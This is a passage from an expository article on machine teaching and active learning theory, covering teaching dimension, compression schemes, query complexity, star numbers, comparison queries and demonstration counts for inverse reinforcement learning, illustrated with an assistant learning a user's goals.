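The proof builds a small teaching set for one goal. A class of VC dimension d produces far fewer than 2^x patterns of answers on x situations when x is a few times larger than d. The teacher chooses a batch of situations and labels that leave as few goals as possible, but at least one. The remaining goals must then produce few patterns on any x − 1 situations, because otherwise the teacher could have swapped some of those situations into the batch and left even fewer goals. She repeats the step for x − 1, x − 2 and so on until one goal remains. The size of each batch is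 roughly proportional to x, so the total is proportional to d². Simon and Zilles asked in 2015 whether a bound proportional to d exists. Proving one this way would require batches of constant size, which Hu and colleagues regard as the bottleneck of their approach.

*Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) shows that the greedy step cannot reach that bound with small batches. In the paper's first construction, the batch is a single situation and the goals are rectangles arranged in N levels. The rectangles in each level all contain a central point that no rectangle from a lower level contains, and each level has more than twice as many rectangles as all the lower levels combined. The label that leaves the fewest goals is therefore a no at the top level's central point, which removes the top level and keeps everything else. The greedy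 method works down one level at a time in this way, so it uses at least N examples.

Three labelled points would have been enough, because a yes at the top central point, a no at a point from a lower level and a no just below the top central point leave exactly one rectangle. Compton and colleagues prove that the greedy count can still grow with the number of goals, though only like the logarithm of the logarithm of that number, for batches of two situations and for batches up to some small fraction of d. This result limits only the greedy method, so a bound proportional to d may still hold. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) proves such a bound for another kind of class, monophonic halfspaces in graphs, whose recursive teaching dimension is at most 2d + 2.

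Nobody knows of a class whose no-clash teaching dimension exceeds its VC dimension. Liu and Li announced a proof that no such class exists, but one step is faulty. It assumes that every class of VC dimension d contains a goal that d examples single out, which would also imply that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension. The ten goals on a circle are a counterexample to both claims, because their VC dimension is 2 and none of them has a teaching set of two examples. Liu and Li's conclusion may still be right, and Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) list it as a key open question in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*.

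### Sample compression

A related problem is how to compress labelled examples that the learner already has. A compressor keeps a few of the examples, perhaps with a short string of extra bits. A reconstructor must then use only what the compressor kept to produce a rule that labels every original example correctly. Moran and colleagues illustrate this with intervals. If 100 points on a line are labelled by whether they fall in some interval, it is enough to keep the leftmost and rightmost points labelled yes, because the interval between them reproduces all 100 labels.

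*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme that keeps on the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits, however large the original set is. The best earlier bound for general classes was exponential in d. Cogentic, a system of several AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof without hints, for about $344. It began with a scheme of order d^16 and improved it in steps.

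Teaching succeeds only if the learner identifies the target itself, whereas compression succeeds if the reconstructor's rule agrees with the target on the examples in the set, even if that rule is outside the class. Suppose the target is a faulty copy in family D, and the set omits the one situation where it errs. The compressor can keep no examples and the reconstructor can return the intended rule, which reproduces every label. This is perfect compression, but it fails as teaching because the target was the copy, not the intended rule.

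Another difference, which Cai and colleagues point out, is that recursive teaching uses an order tailored to the class and can draw examples from any situation, while a compressor can only keep examples from the set it received. Their own compression scheme works with an arbitrary order. It uses the retained examples to pick out certain rules from the class, then takes a weighted vote among them. But for a few well-structured classes, Doliwa and colleagues show how to convert certain teaching orders into compression schemes that keep no labels, and vice versa.

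The compression theorem is the less useful of the two for a developer who wants to know what goal a system learned. It bounds how much of the training data is needed to reproduce the training labels, but undetermined goals cause problems in situations that the training data doesn't cover.

### Preferences that come from a training rule

Ordinary training methods have preferences that nobody chose for the sake of teaching. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, calculate what it takes to teach some of them. Their learners have a list of weights θ and score a situation x by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up, written x·θ. Training chooses the weights that minimize

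(sum of the losses on the examples) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets how strongly the learner favours small ones.

A support vector machine puts the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, so two examples are enough to teach it even a continuous cutoff exactly. The teacher shows one example slightly below the cutoff and one the same distance above it.

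The saving is larger with many weights. Without a penalty, a learner with d weights needs at least d examples before its solution is unique. If the penalty applies to only some of the weights, the teacher needs at least one example for each unpenalised weight, plus one more if any of the target's penalised weights is nonzero. With 1,000 weights, 600 of them penalised, that means at least 401 examples. Ridge regression, which fits numerical values and penalises every weight, needs only one example, although that example's label usually has to be false to offset the penalty.

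For the support vector machine, the count depends on how far the target is from what the learner favours. This learner has no loss on an example whose margin (x·θ, with the sign reversed if the label is no) is at least 1, and otherwise a loss equal to the shortfall. At the final weights, the pull of the examples balances the pull of the penalty:

λθ = Σ gᵢyᵢxᵢ,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 for yes or no, and gᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 for any example with a margin above 1. Multiplying both sides by θ gives λ‖θ‖² on the left, and on the right a sum of terms gᵢ × (margin of example i), none of which can exceed 1. So the teacher needs at least λ‖θ‖² examples, and that number, rounded up, is enough. If ‖θ‖² = 4, she needs 2 examples when λ = 0.5 and 100 when λ = 25. The 100 can all be the same example. A version-space learner would learn nothing from the repetitions, but here each one pulls a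 little harder against the penalty.

Logistic regression follows the same pattern, but each example contributes at most about 0.278 instead of 1, so the second case takes 360 examples. If the teacher only cares about which situations the learner accepts, not the exact weights, one example is enough for either learner, or two if the learner also has a constant term.

*The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies perceptrons, which have no penalty and only try to put each example on the right side of the boundary. Teaching a perceptron the boundary takes a number of examples proportional to d. Most of them lie exactly on the boundary, and the teacher arranges them so that tilting it in any direction puts at least one on the wrong side.

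A kernel perceptron draws its boundary using combinations of features instead of the features themselves. If it uses products of k features, the number of examples needed to teach the boundary grows in proportion to the number of such products, C(d + k − 1, k), where d is the number of features. With 16 features, there are 136 products when k = 2 and 816 when k = 3. With a Gaussian kernel, which measures how similar two situations are, no finite set of examples teaches the boundary exactly.

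Kumar and colleagues therefore also study approximate success. Under assumptions about the target and the smoothness of the data distribution, a Gaussian kernel perceptron can get within ε of the target's average loss with a finite number of examples, at most d raised to a power that grows like log²(1/ε). The guarantee is only about average loss, so the learner may still be wrong in a rare situation that distinguishes the target from another hypothesis.

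### A preference for short programs

People most often hope that a learner will prefer simple hypotheses. One such learner returns the shortest program that fits all the examples, breaking ties alphabetically and considering only programs that always finish. If the shortest program for the target is L bits long, fewer than 2^(L+1) programs are as short or shorter, and the teacher needs at most one example to rule out each one that computes a different rule. A finite number of examples is therefore enough for any target, although the class of all programs is infinite. This bound is enormous for any interesting program, but a single example usually rules out a large share of the rivals.

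This learner does well on family D if the intended rule is simple. The obvious program for a faulty copy contains the program for the intended rule, plus 16 bits to name the exceptional situation and an instruction to reverse the answer there. Unless the copy has a shorter description, the learner never tries it while the intended rule still fits.

"Meet in a restaurant" is probably a shorter program than "meet wherever Alice prefers", which needs some account of her preferences. An assistant that favours short programs would therefore choose the restaurant goal until an example contradicted it, and none did before the pandemic. Program length also depends on the programming language, so a preference for short programs doesn't determine a ranking without a specified language. Researchers haven't agreed on which language applies to a trained network.

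### What the teacher has to know about the ranking

*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2020) puts the plain, recursive, preference-based and no-clash models into one framework, in which each corresponds to a family of preference functions. It states that teacher and learner use the same function. This is the assumption most likely to fail for a trained system, because the system's preferences come from its training and the teacher has to find out what they are.

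If she knows nothing about them, she can rely only on a teaching set in the strict sense, and the intended rule in family D again needs all 65,534 examples.

Partial knowledge helps only if it is specific. Suppose the teacher knows that the learner ranks exactly 100 faulty copies above the intended rule. She needs 100 examples if she knows which copies they are, but otherwise she still needs all 65,534, because any copy she skips might be one of the hundred.

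Feedback would solve this problem. In the sequential version that Mansouri and colleagues study, the learner reports its current hypothesis after every example. The teacher could see which copy the learner holds, show the situation where that copy errs, and repeat, reaching the intended rule after at most 100 examples. Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with the right preference function, sequential teaching of any finite class needs only a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension. But the teacher must be able to read the learner's current goal directly, and with a trained network people mostly see behaviour, which is the same for all the goals that still fit.

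The teacher can also be wrong about the learner's ranking. If she believes that the learner starts from the intended rule in family D, she will show no examples, because none would be needed. If the learner actually starts from a faulty copy, it will keep that copy, which gives the correct answer in every situation but one. The small counts therefore apply to a learned goal only when someone has established what the system favours and the intended goal ranks near the top.

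## Theorems on learners that must ask

When nobody can state the goal, as with Alice's evenings, the assistant has to choose its questions without knowing the goal. Query complexity is the number of membership queries the best strategy needs to identify the goal, in the worst case over all possible goals.

### The information bound and halving

A lower bound in Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, holds for every class of goals. Each question divides the goals that still fit into those that answer yes and those that answer no. Suppose the reply is always the one that more of the remaining goals give. At least half of them then survive each question, so at least |C|/2^q survive q questions. The learner can stop only when a single goal remains, so it needs

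q ≥ log₂|C|

questions. Choosing questions at random barely helps. A learner that may be wrong a quarter of the time still needs at least log₂|C| − 1.

A learner reaches this bound if it can split the remaining goals evenly every time. Suppose Alice has a price limit on a scale of 1,000 prices. Counting the case where she rejects them all, there are 1,001 possible limits. The assistant asks about the middle price, then about the middle of the remaining half, and so on. It finishes within 10 questions because 2^10 = 1,024. A teacher needs only two examples because it already knows the limit.

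Halving also requires hearing each answer before asking the next question. If all the questions were sent at once, they would have to cover all 1,000 prices, because two neighbouring limits differ on only one price.

Restricting the class of possible goals can greatly reduce the number of questions an assistant needs. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed pooling the blood of army recruits to test for syphilis, since one negative result clears everybody in the pool. A similar method works for goals that require certain features. Suppose an evening has 1,000 yes-or-no features and Alice's goal requires one or two of them. There are 500,500 such goals, so the assistant needs at least 19 questions. It can put the features in order and ask whether Alice would accept an evening with the first *k* present and the rest absent. She accepts exactly when those *k* include everything she requires, so a binary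 search finds the last required feature in at most 10 questions. A second search, with that feature always present, finds the other one, if there is one, in at most 10 more. If her goal could require any number of the features, the assistant would need 1,000 questions.

### Greedy splitting

Often no question splits the goals evenly. The natural strategy is then to ask the question that splits them most evenly. Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proved that this strategy is approximately as good as any other.

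The worst-case version has a short proof. Let Q be the number of questions the best strategy needs, and let R be the number of wrong goals that still fit the answers so far. Some question must rule out at least R/Q of them whichever answer comes back. Otherwise, unhelpful answers could keep every loss below R/Q, and Q questions could not remove all R. The greedy question does at least as well as this one, so each greedy step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/Q of the wrong goals. After Q × ln R steps, the number left is less than one, so it must be zero.

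For the 1,001 price limits, the guarantee allows up to 69 questions, but the greedy strategy uses 10. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) credits the worst-case guarantee to Arkin and colleagues in 1993. Dasgupta's result is that, when some goals are more probable than others, the greedy strategy's average number of questions is at most a constant times ln(1/p) times the best possible average, where p is the probability of the least likely goal.

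Finding the best query strategy is NP-complete, and Bshouty reports that fast methods face the same kind of logarithmic limit here as in finding a teaching set. A learner may also be unable to find the most even split. According to *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012), if a learner's splits are within a factor α of the best, its guarantee weakens by at most a further factor of α.

### Counts for the four families

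In family A, four questions are enough. The assistant asks about the four situations that give the family its VC dimension of 4. Each answer supplies one binary digit of the required feature's number.

In family B, the assistant leaves out one feature at a time, and Alice rejects the evening exactly when she requires the missing feature. This takes 16 questions, which is the minimum because the family has 65,535 goals and 15 answers can distinguish only 32,768.

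Families C and D both take 65,534 questions, since a learner never needs fewer questions than the teaching dimension and there are only 65,534 unseen situations to ask about.

A learner that knows its class is D already knows the intended rule and is unsure only whether the target is that rule or a copy of it. The count for D therefore describes testing better than learning, since it is the number of checks that would rule out a single hidden fault in a system.

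If every goal in D is equally likely, a teacher needs just under 2 examples on average, but a learner still needs about 32,768 questions on average because it has to search for the fault. Putting most of the probability on the intended rule raises the learner's average, because confirming that rule takes the most questions.

### The extended teaching dimension

The information bound is 16 for both B and D, so it cannot explain the gap between them. The teaching dimension can, but it does not determine the query count on its own. It is only 2 for the price limits, which take 10 questions. Hegedüs combined the two measures in 1995, using an extended form of the teaching dimension.

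A specifying set for a yes/no labelling of the situations is a set of situations whose labels fit at most one goal in the class C. The labelling need not come from a goal in C. The extended teaching dimension, ETD(C), is the smallest number k such that every labelling has a specifying set of at most k situations. When a goal in C produces the labelling, a specifying set is a teaching set for that goal, so ETD(C) is at least the teaching dimension.

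The size of the smallest specifying set, for whichever labelling makes it largest, is also a lower bound on the number of questions. Suppose the learner receives answers from an arbitrary labelling. When it stops, at most one goal fits those answers, so the situations it asked about form a specifying set for that labelling.

For the upper bound, let the remaining goals vote on every situation. The majority answers form a labelling, usually one outside the class, and the learner asks about a specifying set for it. If every answer agrees with the vote, at most one goal is left. If some answer goes against the vote, at least half of the goals are gone. The learner therefore needs at most ETD × log₂|C| questions. It can do better by asking ordinary questions whenever one would remove a reasonable share of the goals, and turning to a specifying set only when none would. For an extended teaching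 dimension of at least 2, Bshouty gives the resulting bounds as

max(ETD, log₂|C|) ≤ Q ≤ (ETD / log₂ ETD) × log₂|C| + ETD.

He credits them to Moshkov, who also constructed classes for which the upper bound is tight up to a constant factor. *How many queries are needed to learn?* (Hellerstein, Pillaipakkamnatt and colleagues, 1996) characterizes the classes that a learner can identify with a polynomial number of queries when it may also propose whole rules.

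In family B, any labelling that agrees with the two training situations has a situation labelled yes that turns to no when any one of its features is removed. The labels of that situation and its near misses fit only the goal that requires exactly those features, and the learner never needs more than 16 of these situations. In family D, the labelling given by the intended rule has no specifying set smaller than the full list.

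| Class | Goals | Information bound | Teaching dimension | Extended teaching dimension | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 65,535 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 2^65,534 | 65,534 | 65,534 | 65,534 | 65,534 |
| D | 65,535 | 16 | 65,534 | 65,534 | 65,534 |
| Price limits | 1,001 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Family D becomes easy if the learner can ask a stronger kind of question that Angluin described, the equivalence query. The learner proposes a whole rule, and the reply is either "correct" or a situation where the rule fails. In family D, a learner that proposes the intended rule finishes after one such query, because the counterexample identifies the copy. Family C stays hard even for learners that use both kinds of query. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) cites a lower bound for them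 of log₂(4/3) times the VC dimension, or about 27,200 for C. To answer an equivalence query, a person has to find a flaw anywhere in a complete rule. Random checks can replace that person, but they find only flaws that come up reasonably often.

### Approximate identification

Exact identification fails for every infinite family of goals. Beros, Gao and Zilles (2016) prove in *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* that only finite families have a finite extended teaching dimension. In every infinite family, infinitely many goals approach some labelling of the situations, each agreeing with it on more situations than the last, so infinitely many goals fit any finite list of that labelling's answers.

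Theorists therefore usually require the learner to be right in all but a share ε of situations, weighted by how often each occurs. In the standard setting, the learner has a large supply of unlabelled situations, and only the labels it requests are counted. If it requests labels for random situations, it needs on the order of d/ε of them, where d is the VC dimension. The question is how many fewer labels it needs if it chooses which situations to ask about.

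For price limits the saving is enormous. The count grows like log(1/ε), so 20 questions bring the error below one in a million.

Half-planes behave differently, although their VC dimension is only 3. A half-plane accepts every point on one side of a straight line. Suppose 1,000 equally likely evenings lie on a circle, and Alice accepts none of them. For each evening, some line separates it from the other 999. If the assistant skips an evening, a half-plane that accepts only that evening still fits Alice's answers, so the assistant must ask about all 1,000 to be sure of getting them all right. The number of questions grows like 1/ε, about the same as when labelling randomly chosen examples.

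Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure this difference with the star number. It is the largest *s* for which there are *s* situations x₁, …, x_s and a central goal h₀ with *s* rivals h₁, …, h_s, such that, among those situations, each rival hᵢ disagrees with h₀ at xᵢ and nowhere else. A star is a small copy of family D. Price limits have a star number of 2, because a rival limit that is wrong about a distant price is also wrong about every price in between. For half-planes it is infinite, as the circle shows. When the answers contain no mistakes, Hanneke and Yang prove that the number of labels needed for the worst distribution of situations lies, up to constant factors, between

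max{min(s, 1/ε), d, log min(1/ε, |C|)} and min{s, d/ε, s·d/log s} × log(1/ε).

The number of queries therefore grows like log(1/ε) when the star number is finite, and at least as fast as 1/ε when it is infinite. A finite star number can still be large. For example, if Alice accepts a single range of values that covers at least 1% of the scale, the star number is between 200 and 202.

The disagreement coefficient is a measure for one particular goal and one distribution of situations. Take all the goals that differ from the target h on at most a share r of situations, and call this set B(h, r). Let DIS be the set of situations on which at least two of them disagree. The coefficient is

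θ(r₀) = the largest value of P(DIS(B(h, r))) / r over r > r₀, or 1 if that is smaller.

The disagreement coefficient θ bounds how often a learner asks when it goes through situations as they arrive and asks only when the remaining goals disagree. If those goals are all within r of the target, the learner asks about at most a share θ × r of new situations. When the goal is a price limit and prices are spread evenly, limits within r of the true one disagree only in a band of width 2r, so θ is 2. When the situations are points on a circle, the goals are half-planes, and Alice accepts none of the points, the half-planes that each contain a share r or less of the circle together cover all of it, so θ grows like 1/r as r shrinks. Hanneke and Yang prove that the largest value of θ over all goals and distributions is the smaller of the star number and 1/r₀, where r₀ is the smallest r considered.

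The worst case for half-planes occurs when Alice accepts only a small part of the circle. If she accepts half of it, nearby half-planes can only shift the two ends of her range, and the coefficient is about 4. Asking then works almost as well as it does for prices. An assistant has trouble when the goal makes an exception for a small region, because it gets no hint of where that region is until it asks about a point there.

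### Asking which of two is better

People often find it easier to compare two options than to judge one. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) assumes that each yes or no answer depends on a numerical score, and lets the learner also ask which of two situations scores higher. For example, the learner can ask whether Alice liked a restaurant, and which of two restaurants she liked more.

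For half-planes, comparisons make the number of questions logarithmic again. In each round, the learner labels 30 random points and uses at most 30 comparisons to find the accepted point *q* with the lowest score and the rejected point closest to the line. Let *p* and *r* be the neighbours of *q* on the outline of the accepted points. Moving from *q* towards either of them never lowers the score, so the learner can label every point in the wedge between those two directions yes without asking. The same argument gives a wedge of rejected points. With probability at least one half, a round labels at least half of the points still unlabelled. By this count, a million restaurants take roughly 2,400 questions on average, whereas yes-or-no questions alone could require all million.

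Kane and colleagues define a general measure, the inference dimension, as the smallest number *k* such that, in any *k* situations, the answers about some *k* − 1 of them determine the label of the remaining one. It is 3 for price limits and 5 for half-planes. The number of questions grows like log(1/ε) if the inference dimension is finite and at least like 1/ε if it is infinite.

The inference dimension of half-spaces is infinite in three or more dimensions. Kane and colleagues arrange *n* points so that one half-space accepts none of them and, for each point, another accepts only that point. Answers about the other points, including comparisons among them, don't reveal whether the goal accepts a given point. This is the same structure as family D, so the learner needs a number of questions proportional to *n*.

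The obstacle can disappear when the situations have short descriptions. Suppose a goal adds up weights for N yes-or-no features and accepts a situation if the total passes a cutoff. With yes-or-no questions alone, identifying such a goal can require asking about all 2^N situations, or 65,536 for 16 features. With comparisons, it takes on the order of N² log² N questions, which is 4,096 for 16 features before constant factors. Nobody had found a way to choose those questions without computation that grows like 2^N. The obstacle can also disappear when the distribution is well behaved. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) proves that, under weak assumptions about the distribution, the bad arrangements become extremely unlikely in a random sample.

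A learner that asks for comparisons still needs many answers when the class of possible preferences is rich. Alanazi and colleagues study preferences in which the choice on one attribute may depend on others, as when Alice wants an outdoor table in summer and an indoor one in winter. The learner shows Alice two options that differ in one attribute and asks which she prefers. With 16 two-valued attributes and no limit on these dependencies, the VC dimension is 65,535, so the learner needs at least that many answers. If each attribute may depend on at most one other, their lower bound on the VC dimension is 31. The assumption about dependencies makes more difference here than the form of the question.

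### The cost of wrong answers

If each answer is independently wrong with probability at most β, the number of questions in Hanneke and Yang's bounds grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2β)². This factor is 1.6 for β = 0.1, 25 for β = 0.4, and 100 for β = 0.45.

Mistakes that cluster on the hard cases are more expensive. Suppose Alice's answers disagree with her real goal 5% of the time overall, but nearly all the mistakes concern evenings close to her limit, where she is almost guessing. If ν is the overall rate of disagreement, the worst-case number of labels is, up to logarithmic factors, on the order of

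(ν²/ε²) × d + min(s, d/ε).

For ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 2,500 × d. The second adds at most 1,000 × d, so the star number makes little difference. Learning a price limit, which took 10 questions without noise, may now take thousands. Choosing the questions still helps, since labelling random examples would need on the order of 51,000 × d.

Comparisons have the same weakness. Kane and colleagues mention a model in which the chance of preferring the first option is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. For scores of 1.001 and 1.0001, that chance is 50.02%, so finding the better option with 95% confidence would take about 13 million independent answers to the same question.

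Repeating a question doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake each time. In family D, one persistent wrong answer makes the intended rule indistinguishable from a faulty copy, whatever else the learner asks. In family B, a goal that requires eight features differs from each of its rivals in at least 128 situations, so the learner can still tell them apart despite one wrong answer.

One general strategy for noisy answers, from Hanneke and Yang, is to group similar situations and take the majority answer in each group. This works when neighbouring situations usually have the same answer, but it would erase the isolated exceptions that define family D. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives another that stays within a factor of order log|C| of the best possible number of queries, even when no goal in the class matches every answer.

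### Questions that nobody can pose or judge

The small counts for A and B assume that the learner can ask about any combination of features. Many combinations may be impossible, such as a confirmed table at a closed restaurant. Others may be meaningless to the person judging them. Kane and colleagues cite 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum in which learners that could ask about anything performed poorly. They suggest that some of the invented examples amounted to noise that a human judge couldn't sensibly label.

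One remedy is to ask only about situations from an existing pool, but some pools require many more questions. Suppose family A's pool contains only 15 evenings, each lacking a different one of the first 15 features. If Alice requires the sixteenth, she accepts every evening, and each answer eliminates one rival, so the assistant needs 15 questions instead of 4. For family B, suppose the pool contains every evening with exactly eight features. If Alice requires all 16, she rejects all 12,870 evenings, and the assistant has to ask about each one, because each would satisfy a goal that requires just its eight features. The numbers 15 and 12,870 are the star numbers of the two families. Hanneke and Yang prove that, over all pools of *m* situations, the largest extended teaching dimension is the smaller of *m* and the star number.

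The greedy guarantee compares the greedy strategy only with other strategies that use the same set of queries, as *Average-Case Active Learning with Costs* (2009) makes explicit. If that set lacks the situation that would distinguish the candidate objectives, even a strategy close to the best one does little to identify the intended objective.

An efficient set of questions also rarely reveals that the class is wrong. *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (Meek, Simard and Zhu, 2016) uses the term "invalidation set" for examples that a learner with the available features cannot fit. For any goal outside family B, at most 17 well-chosen examples would rule out the whole family, but the learner doesn't know which ones to ask for. The 16 questions that identify a goal in B almost never reveal the problem, because every pattern of answers except 16 yeses fits exactly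 one goal in the family. If Alice's real goal follows a rule in B with one exception, the assistant finishes its questions with one goal left and no contradiction.

Finally, the theorems assume that the answer to each question is correct. Before the pandemic, an assistant could have asked Alice whether she would want a restaurant table during a lockdown, if its features had included lockdowns. She might have misjudged what a lockdown would be like and said yes.

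## Theorems on reward functions

Each flight Alice picked had to score at least as high as the ones she turned down, so her choices gave her assistant inequalities rather than yes-or-no labels. The same happens in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner tries to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. Behaviour never determines the reward function completely, so the number of examples needed depends on how much of it the learner has to recover.

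### Many reward functions, one policy

Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to the reward of every state, does not change which policies are optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a change of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it doesn't matter which set a learner infers.

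This ambiguity matters more when two reward functions express different preferences but lead to the same behaviour in the environment the learner observes. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a location x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a location y along the way is too, but less so. Watching the agent for longer in the same maze doesn't settle the question, but moving the walls does, because the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

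A reward function that gives every state the same reward is consistent with any observed behavior in any environment. Every policy is optimal under it, so a learner can exclude it only by assumption.

A learner that only has to behave well in one environment doesn't need to learn the full set of preferences. Its target can be the behavioural equivalence class, which contains all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) characterized this class, and *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) uses it to count the demonstrations needed.

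Suppose each state s has a list of known features φ(s), and its reward is θ·φ(s), where θ is a list of weights. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted total of each feature that an agent collects if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π. Its discounted total reward is then θ·μ(s, a). A standard theorem states that if changing one action at a time never improves a policy, nothing does. So π is optimal exactly when

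θ·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that π takes there, and every alternative b. Each inequality keeps the weights on one side of a plane through zero, which is why mathematicians call the region a half-space. The class is the overlap of all these half-spaces. A demonstration supplies only the inequalities for the states it visits.

### A grid with six cells

Brown and Niekum give the example of a grid with two rows of three cells. The top left cell is the exit. The top middle cell is grey, and the other five, including the exit, are white. An agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Let *w* be the reward for a white cell and *g* the reward for the grey one, and let γ = 0.9.

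From the top right cell, the short route to the exit crosses the grey cell and the long route goes around it through the bottom row. The teacher's policy takes the long route, which is at least as good as the short one if

*w*(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) ≥ *w* + 0.9*g* + 0.81*w*,

or *g* ≤ 2.539*w*. The policy also heads for the exit when it could bump into a wall and collect more white cells, which requires *w* ≤ 0. Every other inequality follows from these two. The behavioural equivalence class therefore contains the weights for which white cells are not rewarding and crossing the grey cell costs at least 2.539 times as much as crossing a white one.

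A single demonstration starting in the top right cell identifies this class. Its first move, down, is enough, because comparing it with going left gives *g* ≤ 2.539*w*, and comparing it with bumping into the wall gives *w* ≤ 0.

A demonstration that starts below the grey cell is much less informative. The agent moves left and then up to the exit, although going up and then left would have taken the same number of steps. This shows that *w* ≤ 0 and *g* ≤ *w*, but not how much worse the grey cell is. The weights *w* = −1 and *g* = −2 fit, and a learner that adopts them will cross the grey cell from the top right, because that route scores −3.61 and the long one −4.10. If the real weights are −1 and −3, the short route scores −4.51, which is worse than the long one. Repeating the demonstration from the bottom row would never correct this learner, but a demonstration from the top right cell,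 the distinguishing situation, would.

### Choosing demonstrations by set cover

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, starts from the teacher's reward function and computes the optimal policy, the feature totals μ(s, a) and all the inequalities that define the class. Many of these inequalities are redundant, so the algorithm uses linear programming to find and remove those that the others imply. In the six-cell grid, two inequalities remain.

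The algorithm then generates demonstrations from every possible starting state and lists which of the remaining inequalities each one supplies. It picks demonstrations by greedy set cover until they supply every inequality. The list of inequalities is finite even though there are infinitely many rival reward functions.

Brown and Niekum state the guarantee as a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which compares how much a fixed number of greedy picks covers with how much the best picks of the same number cover. Only the logarithmic guarantee applies to the number of picks needed to cover everything. If each demonstration is a single state and action, and there are four actions, a demonstration supplies at most three inequalities, so the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 times the smallest possible size.

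They compared the algorithm with a method that Cakmak and Lopes proposed in 2012, which repeatedly picks the demonstration that most reduces the volume of weights that still fit the demonstrations. That method estimates the volume by sampling random points. They averaged the results over 20 random 9 by 9 grids with eight features.

| Method | State–action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
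|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |
| Set cover, redundant inequalities kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 |
| Random choice | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

Policy loss is the reward that the learner's policy gives up compared with the teacher's. Volume minimization used fewer examples because it stopped too early. The greedy guarantee implies that the smallest sufficient set averages at least 17.16/1.83, or about 9.4 pairs, which is more than volume minimization ever used. Ties between actions are one cause of the early stopping. If a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the two inequalities together force an exact equality. The weights that satisfy it form a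 flat set with zero volume, so the method measures no remaining uncertainty and stops, even if the set still contains very different reward functions.

Random selection is a more informative comparison. With about as many pairs as the set-cover method used, it gave a loss of only 0.015, far below that of volume minimization. Careful selection mattered more for rare situations. The learner chose a wrong action in 10.1% of states after random examples and in 0.7% after selected ones.

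A learner that watches an expert without choosing where the expert starts has to wait until each relevant state comes up. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a bound on how long this takes. If the expert visits S different states, and each appears in a demonstration with probability at least p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner has seen them all after

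N ≥ ln(S/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p))

demonstrations. For 100 states, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 757 demonstrations. If the rarest state appears in one demonstration in a thousand, it is 7,598. A teacher who can start in that state needs to show it once.

Brown and Niekum also used their teaching sets as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. In 100 random 10 by 10 grids, the learner picked a state and saw an optimal course of action from there. Asking where the learner was least sure of the right action ended up no better than asking at random. Asking where its current best guess might lose the most reward came close to the teaching set. The teaching sets were built greedily and only approximate the smallest possible set, so they are not a strict lower limit.

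These counts apply to a version-space learner. Brown and Niekum tested a learner that also assumes its demonstrations come from a good teacher. For each candidate reward function, it computes the demonstrations a good teacher would have given, and it lowers the candidate's probability if the actual demonstrations are much more or less informative than those. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, with 50 random reward functions, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than a standard one. The advantage depends on the demonstrations coming from a good teacher, as they did in this test.

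### Letting the learner choose the environment

Amin and Singh let the learner build any environment on a fixed set of d states, put the agent in it, and see the agent's whole optimal policy. The learner can then recover every state's reward, up to a change of units, with an error of at most a fraction ε of the gap between the lowest and highest rewards.

It begins by finding the best state. It groups the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state it prefers. One environment can hold all d/2 pairs, so each environment eliminates half of the candidates, and only the best state is left after log₂ d environments. Finding the worst state takes another log₂ d environments.

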